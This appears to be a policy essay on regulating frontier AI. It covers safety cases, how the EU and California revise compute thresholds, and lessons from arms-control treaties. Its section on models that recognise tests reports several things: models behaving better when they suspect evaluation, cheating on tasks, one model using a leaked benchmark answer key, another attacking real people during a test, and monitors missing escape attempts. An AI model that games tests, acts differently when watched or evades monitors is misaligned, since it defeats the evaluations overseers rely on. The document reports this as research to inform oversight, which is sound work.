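A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It can address a new danger without anyone having to change a numerical threshold, and it requires the developer to explain why the system is safe enough. The AI Act includes a limited version of this, because a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. But someone has to decide whether the argument succeeds, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about how much Anthropic's risk reports prove. The problem is bigger between rival states. Chinese inspectors can count American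 chips, but they would have little reason to accept an American company's argument that its new model is harmless.

### Models that recognise tests

Capability triggers and safety cases both depend on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Britain's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

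A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so a better measure is how often the suspicion affects a decision. Anthropic looked for this effect in its own audits using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

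Older models could already tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The score doesn't measure how often models think about tests unprompted.

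Models may behave better when they notice a test, and one small experiment supports this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

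OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The two findings may be compatible, because the sentence given to Fable 5.2 also revealed roughly what the test measured.

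A regulator therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test results. More testing of the same kind won't help either. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of runs lets an average score reveal the gap between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose testers average equal numbers of test-like and ordinary sessions. A model that misbehaves in half of each kind gets the same score as one that never misbehaves in test-like sessions and always does in ordinary ones.

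In one worked example, a law allows a model to scheme, or secretly work against its users, in up to 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test runs, so it seems to comply. But if recognising tests lowers its rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of ordinary use. To detect this, an auditor has to compare sessions that look like tests with matched sessions that look like ordinary work. For a new model, the best examples of ordinary work exist only after release.

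Tests can still show that a model is able to do something dangerous. If a model designs a working cyberattack under supervision, the regulator knows it has that ability, whereas a model that fails might be hiding the ability or need better tools. A dangerous result should therefore be enough to bring in restrictions, but lifting them should take more than a clean result. Regulators still have to check how a model got a high score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

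Developers may also say that bad behaviour in a test doesn't count because the model thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines this excuse in the case of Mythos 5, which tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In reconstructions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment despite this excuse.

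Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what it thinks about a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, according to 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that needs long reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each has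 gaps.

### How the EU and California revise their thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by a law. Under Article 97 of the *EU AI Act*, this power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Either can also block a particular change within three months, a period that can be extended by three more. A change therefore normally takes three to six months after the Commission finishes drafting it.

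The Act has no formula or deadline for changing its threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP after two years. At the growth rate Ansari cites, the compute used for frontier training would have grown 16-fold by then. Many more models therefore cross the threshold, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 could be matched with about 10^24 in 2026, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Weil and colleagues expect thresholds to cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and changing the number can't fix both errors.

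The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is probably the quickest way to deal with a surprise, but somebody has to notice the model first. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

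Most other changes to the Act need full legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, took about eight months from proposal to publication. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards in October 2026. By then the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

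California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes for the state legislature to pass. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the original law. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 12-fold in that time. If they improve tenfold a year, it would fall about 180-fold. An outdated definition in California might lead to some missing safety reports, but a treaty with an equally outdated training cap could let a company legally build the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

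### A yearly review when abilities double every four months

Suppose a regulator measures ability by the length of task a model can finish alone, and that length doubles every four months. The regulator considers models dangerous once they can finish 80-hour tasks. At the January review the best models manage 10 hours, well below that level, so the regulator changes nothing. By the next January the length has doubled three times, to 80 hours. The regulator tightens the rules at once, but the change takes six months to become law, and by then models can manage about 226 hours.

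If reviews are T months apart, a change takes L months to come into force and ability doubles every d months, ability can grow by a factor of

2^((T + L)/d)

before a new rule can respond. The regulator has to leave at least that much room between the limit and the danger.

| Review schedule | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, changes apply at once | 4 | 8 | 64 |
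| Yearly, changes take six months | 8 | 23 | 512 |
| Quarterly, changes take six months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Quarterly, changes take one month | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |

With yearly reviews and a six-month delay, the regulator in the example would have to act when models reached about 3.5 hours. Models passed that point six months before the January review, so the regulator should have tightened the rules at the previous January's review, when the best models could manage only 75 minutes. Tightening them that early would have been hard to defend to companies or voters.

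Quarterly reviews with quick rule changes need a much smaller safety margin, but the regulator must be able to test new models every three months and have the legislature's authority to act on the results. The regulator also can't be sure how fast AI abilities will double, because the pace may increase between reviews if AI speeds up its own development.

### Automatic tightening or expert discretion

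A law or treaty could avoid the delay by tightening automatically. For example, it might divide the compute cap by three every year to match the expected improvement in training methods. Companies could plan for these reductions, and officials would not have to argue for each one. This schedule would also reverse the effect of the vetoes in MIRI's draft. If the cap fell unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it unchanged, neither could stop the reduction alone.

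But the drafters would have to guess the rate. If they divide the cap by three each year and methods improve tenfold a year, the cap will be 37 times too high after three years. It will be 37 times too low if they divide it by ten and methods improve only threefold. In that second case, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would have fallen to 10^21, and inspectors would be stopping training runs that 16 H100s could finish in two days. Universities and small companies would have good reason to call this absurd, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement would have a popular excuse.

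A technical body could follow the evidence instead. It could respond to a sudden discovery, relax a limit that turned out to be unnecessary, and deal with changes that a formula ignores, such as better tools. Weil and colleagues describe three worries about giving officials this freedom: companies may be unable to predict the rules, and officials may extend them far beyond what legislators intended or lack the staff or knowledge to do the job well. Weil and colleagues suggest regular reviews with fixed procedures, enough expert staff, and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency with powers over extreme risks can't use them to regulate ordinary chatbots.

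Those remedies suit a domestic agency better than an international one. A purpose clause wouldn't settle a dispute between American and Chinese experts about whether a test result was alarming, particularly if the model might have detected that it was being tested. Each government might also suspect the other's experts of using the limit to hold back rival companies. Governments might not join an international agency that could overrule them, but they could stall one that couldn't. A council that decides when a pause should end would face the same dilemma.

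Combining a fixed schedule with a technical body's discretion looks better than using either alone. The cap could fall threefold a year by default, and the technical body could choose anything from no reduction, if progress stopped, to a ninefold one, which would nearly keep up with methods that improved tenfold a year. Larger changes would need both governments to agree, except for emergency cuts that lapsed after 30 days, as in MIRI's draft. This still wouldn't keep up with sixtyfold progress, and governments would have to accept in advance that the cap might fall more than 700-fold in three years. But they would know the worst case before they signed, which they wouldn't if the body had complete freedom.

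National law would have to change as quickly as the treaty's cap. If the treaty body lowered the cap overnight but the American licensing threshold stayed the same until Congress voted, American companies could legally keep training above the treaty's limit for months. Congress could avoid this by tying the threshold to the treaty body's latest cap. But that would let a body that includes Chinese officials decide what American companies may do, and many senators who could accept a fixed cap might vote against it.

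## What earlier treaties did when technology changed

Governments have faced outdated treaty limits before, on battleships, missiles, nerve agents and refrigerator gases. New technology strained nearly all of these treaties but rarely ended one by itself. More often, it gave governments that already disliked a treaty a better reason to leave, or it let both sides build more dangerous weapons without breaking the rules.

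### Treaties that ended

| Agreement | What it limited | What changed | How it ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies | Navies built other ships, and carriers became more important | Japan gave notice in 1934 | 13 years |
| SALT I interim agreement | American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | One missile could carry several warheads | Its planned term ran out | 5 years |
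| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | More countries acquired missiles, and interceptors improved | The United States withdrew in 2002 | 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Russia tested a banned missile, and China built many | The United States withdrew in 2019 | 31 years |
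| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's enrichment of uranium | Enrichment machines improved | The United States withdrew in 2018 | 2 years |
| New START | Deployed American and Russian strategic weapons | Russia developed new types, and China's arsenal grew | It expired in February 2026 | 15 years |

The 1922 naval treaty pushed states towards building the types of warship whose numbers it didn't limit. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of them could start a new battleship for ten years. But they could build any number of smaller warships, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. The navies soon built cruisers of almost exactly that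 size, so in London in 1930 the three largest agreed to limit cruisers too. That agreement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

Aircraft carriers were so new in 1922 that the Washington Naval Treaty classed the existing ones as experimental. It let each country turn two large ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

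The Washington Naval Treaty required a conference on technical developments after eight years because its drafters expected surprises. But the treaty ended because Japan resented its lower limit. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister had accepted that limit because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and wanted equality. A UK Parliament treaty record dates Japan's notice of withdrawal to 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. Since a battleship took about four years to build, the other navies had time to respond.

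In 1972, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. But engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and the United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without breaking the launcher limits. This is probably the closest parallel to a compute cap that becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The later START treaties also limited warheads, and verifying those limits required on-site inspections.

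The ABM Treaty, signed the same year, limited missile defences because each side might otherwise build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. It survived a serious Soviet violation. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the breach six years later and dismantled the radar. The delay was tolerable because one radar couldn't protect the whole Soviet Union, and building the rest of a national defence would have taken years and been easy to see.

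When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse and, as Finke notes, possible missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Russia had refused to amend the treaty to allow a broader defence. Technology and politics are hard to separate here, but a treaty between two countries no longer addressed the threat that worried one of them.

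The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, and its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia then developed a banned missile by splitting the tests between two launchers. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships, and over short distances from a mobile one. Russia denied breaking the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* attributes the American withdrawal to the failure to resolve this dispute. But the United States also disliked being bound by the treaty when China wasn't. By American estimates, more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had joined.

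### Iran's centrifuges and the end of New START

Centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors or bombs by spinning it as a gas. Like AI chips, they are machines that inspectors can count and that engineers keep improving. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, and also restricted its testing of better ones. Without that second rule, the cap on numbers would soon have done little to limit enrichment, because a newer Iranian model does at least five times as much work, so about 1,000 of them could replace all 5,060.

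The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits meant to give other countries time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. Under them, Iran would need about a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, instead of two or three months. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump considered the deal too weak and too short, and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2023 a Pentagon official estimated that Iran would need only about 12 days. Much of the drop came from Iran's new stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran could in principle give up that stock, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about better centrifuges.

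New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) describes mixed success in applying the treaty to new weapons. Russia accepted that the treaty covered a new heavy missile and a hypersonic glide vehicle, but its nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone remained outside the treaty. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to respect the main limits.

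In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). A senior American official complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and wanted future talks to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

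Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement.

Technology clearly outpaced only one of the six agreements, SALT I. This offers little reassurance to supporters of AI limits, because an AI treaty would face the same disputes over status, third countries and changes of government, along with much faster technical change. Four of the six lasted more than ten years, which is roughly what Plan A needs, and two lasted about thirty. But governments sign treaties where restraint already looks possible, so these lifespans probably make an AI treaty look more promising than it is.

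### Agreements designed to change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It grew out of the Vienna Convention, a 1985 agreement that mainly committed governments to research. The first version of the protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within five years governments had agreed that rich countries should stop producing them by 1996.

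Members of the Montreal Protocol could move quickly because the treaty has an adjustment procedure. They meet every year and can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because it needs an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes.

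An AI treaty could borrow the panels and the distinction between adjusting a number and adding a new rule. The voting rule wouldn't help the United States and China, because a two-thirds majority of two countries requires both to agree. The timetable would also be too slow. If AI abilities doubled every four months, they could grow about 23-fold between one annual meeting and the date the next meeting's decision took effect.

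The ozone treaty had two further advantages. Companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer. (One group of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and an amendment to limit them took effect in 2019.) Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

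The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making or keeping any toxic chemical as a weapon. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers a newly invented nerve agent from the start. Separate lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

The lists have lagged far behind new weapons. A Russian chemist revealed the existence of the Novichok nerve agents in 1992, but governments added them to the lists only after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the change took effect in 2020. During that time the weapons were illegal, but inspectors had no routine duty to look for them.

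Earlier drafters left a loophole by banning a specific technique. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre recall that the rules before the First World War prohibited poison gas only when projectiles released it, so they did not cover the chlorine Germany released from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Lamberth and Scharre contrast those rules with the successful ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power.

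MIRI's draft treaty similarly combines a general ban on superintelligence with numerical limits that inspectors can apply. But a purpose test works less well for AI than for chemical weapons, because a company can train a dangerous model while sincerely intending to cure diseases, whereas nobody needs tonnes of nerve agent for a harmless reason.

By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so the convention has been far more successful at eliminating stocks that governments declare than at stopping a government determined to cheat.

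### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to write it, but by then was already expanding its biological weapons programme. Genetic engineering had just become possible, and Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that it could produce better weapons.

Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign intelligence agencies couldn't prove otherwise. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

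The programme therefore stayed secret for well over a decade, even though many people were involved. This weakens the hope that whistleblowers would quickly expose a forbidden AI project, though a Soviet biologist had far fewer safe ways to speak out than MIRI's draft would provide. The programme also shows how research bans can fail. A promising new technique made cheating more attractive just as the treaty took effect, and laboratories could pursue it behind a plausible civilian front.

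Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. This is an example of the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, in a technology that, like AI, has large civilian uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, did better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. But chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas it can regrow a stock of anthrax from a vial.

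### How well the comparison fits AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. Hatz reports that critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template but argues that humanity can't yet carry out arms control for AI safely.

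One of Hatz's examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The shock of the atomic bomb made governments consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. A serious AI accident might create a similar opportunity, probably a short one, which could be lost if the proposal looked designed to keep America ahead.

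Civilian use doesn't rule out a treaty, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it matters because it affects what inspectors have to see. The hardest technologies to control are those whose military and civilian versions look alike and that are widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI seems to have both features. A cap on all large training runs would avoid the need to tell military from civilian systems, but it would restrict civilian development too. No treaty described here required the parties to give up anything with comparable commercial value.

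Unlike a battleship, a model can also be copied, so a government could keep a copy on a drive after saying it had deleted the model. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change a system's software after inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build a missile. For these reasons, chips are most comparable to centrifuges, while model weights may be closer to vials of anthrax.

AI is changing much faster than battleships did. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in 13 years, the length of time the Washington treaty lasted. If battleships had improved at that rate, a navy in 1936 could have matched a 35,000-ton ship with one that weighed 22 kilograms.

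Speed also affects why states comply. Lamberth and Scharre think that the main reason is reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a standard condition for when that fear is enough. Let G be the gain from cheating for one period, v the benefit of mutual restraint in each period, ψ the chance that others detect the cheating, and δ the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If detection ends the deal for good, the government complies when

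G ≤ ψ × δ/(1 − δ) × v

If a government values next year 90% as much as this year and expects a 50% chance of being caught, it would resist a year of cheating worth up to 4.5 times the treaty's yearly benefit. This calculation assumes that each state can still punish the other after a violation. That assumption fits missile treaties fairly well, because a few extra missiles seldom left a rival unable to respond. But if one breakout could give a state lasting control over its rival, the rival's threat to abandon the treaty later would not deter it.

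### Are temporary limits worth having?

Lamberth and Scharre argue that even partly successful agreements can make rivalry more stable and reduce suffering in war. Nuclear history gives this view some support. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, though much of the decline was due to the end of the Cold War. Lamberth and Scharre also think that controls on large-scale compute could work even if some chips evaded them, because a violator would need a great many chips in one project. That argument gets weaker as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

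Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, argue that detection alone was useless under the Treaty of Versailles, because other governments knew Germany was violating it and did nothing that would have stopped it. They add that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a cheating rival went on learning. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that meaningful limits between deeply opposed rivals are politically impossible.

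Gray's claim seems too strong, since the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years and the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. The Versailles example is more troubling for AI, because governments had years to react to German rearmament and still failed, and they might have only months to react to an AI breakout.

The value of a limit that some parties evade depends on the kind of danger. If a rival hides 50 of its 1,000 missiles and scraps the rest, a treaty has still removed most of the threat. If a single hidden project can build a superintelligence that escapes control, catching 95% of such projects may only delay the disaster. That delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer, a purpose that pauses in building battleships never had.

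With few large warships to build during that pause, Britain lost much of its capacity to make armour and heavy guns, which slowed its rearmament in the late 1930s. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly use this as a warning about how restraint can weaken the side that complies. But the lost capacity also meant that the race restarted slowly. Under MIRI's agreement or Plan A, the growing stock of chips would let the race restart quickly.
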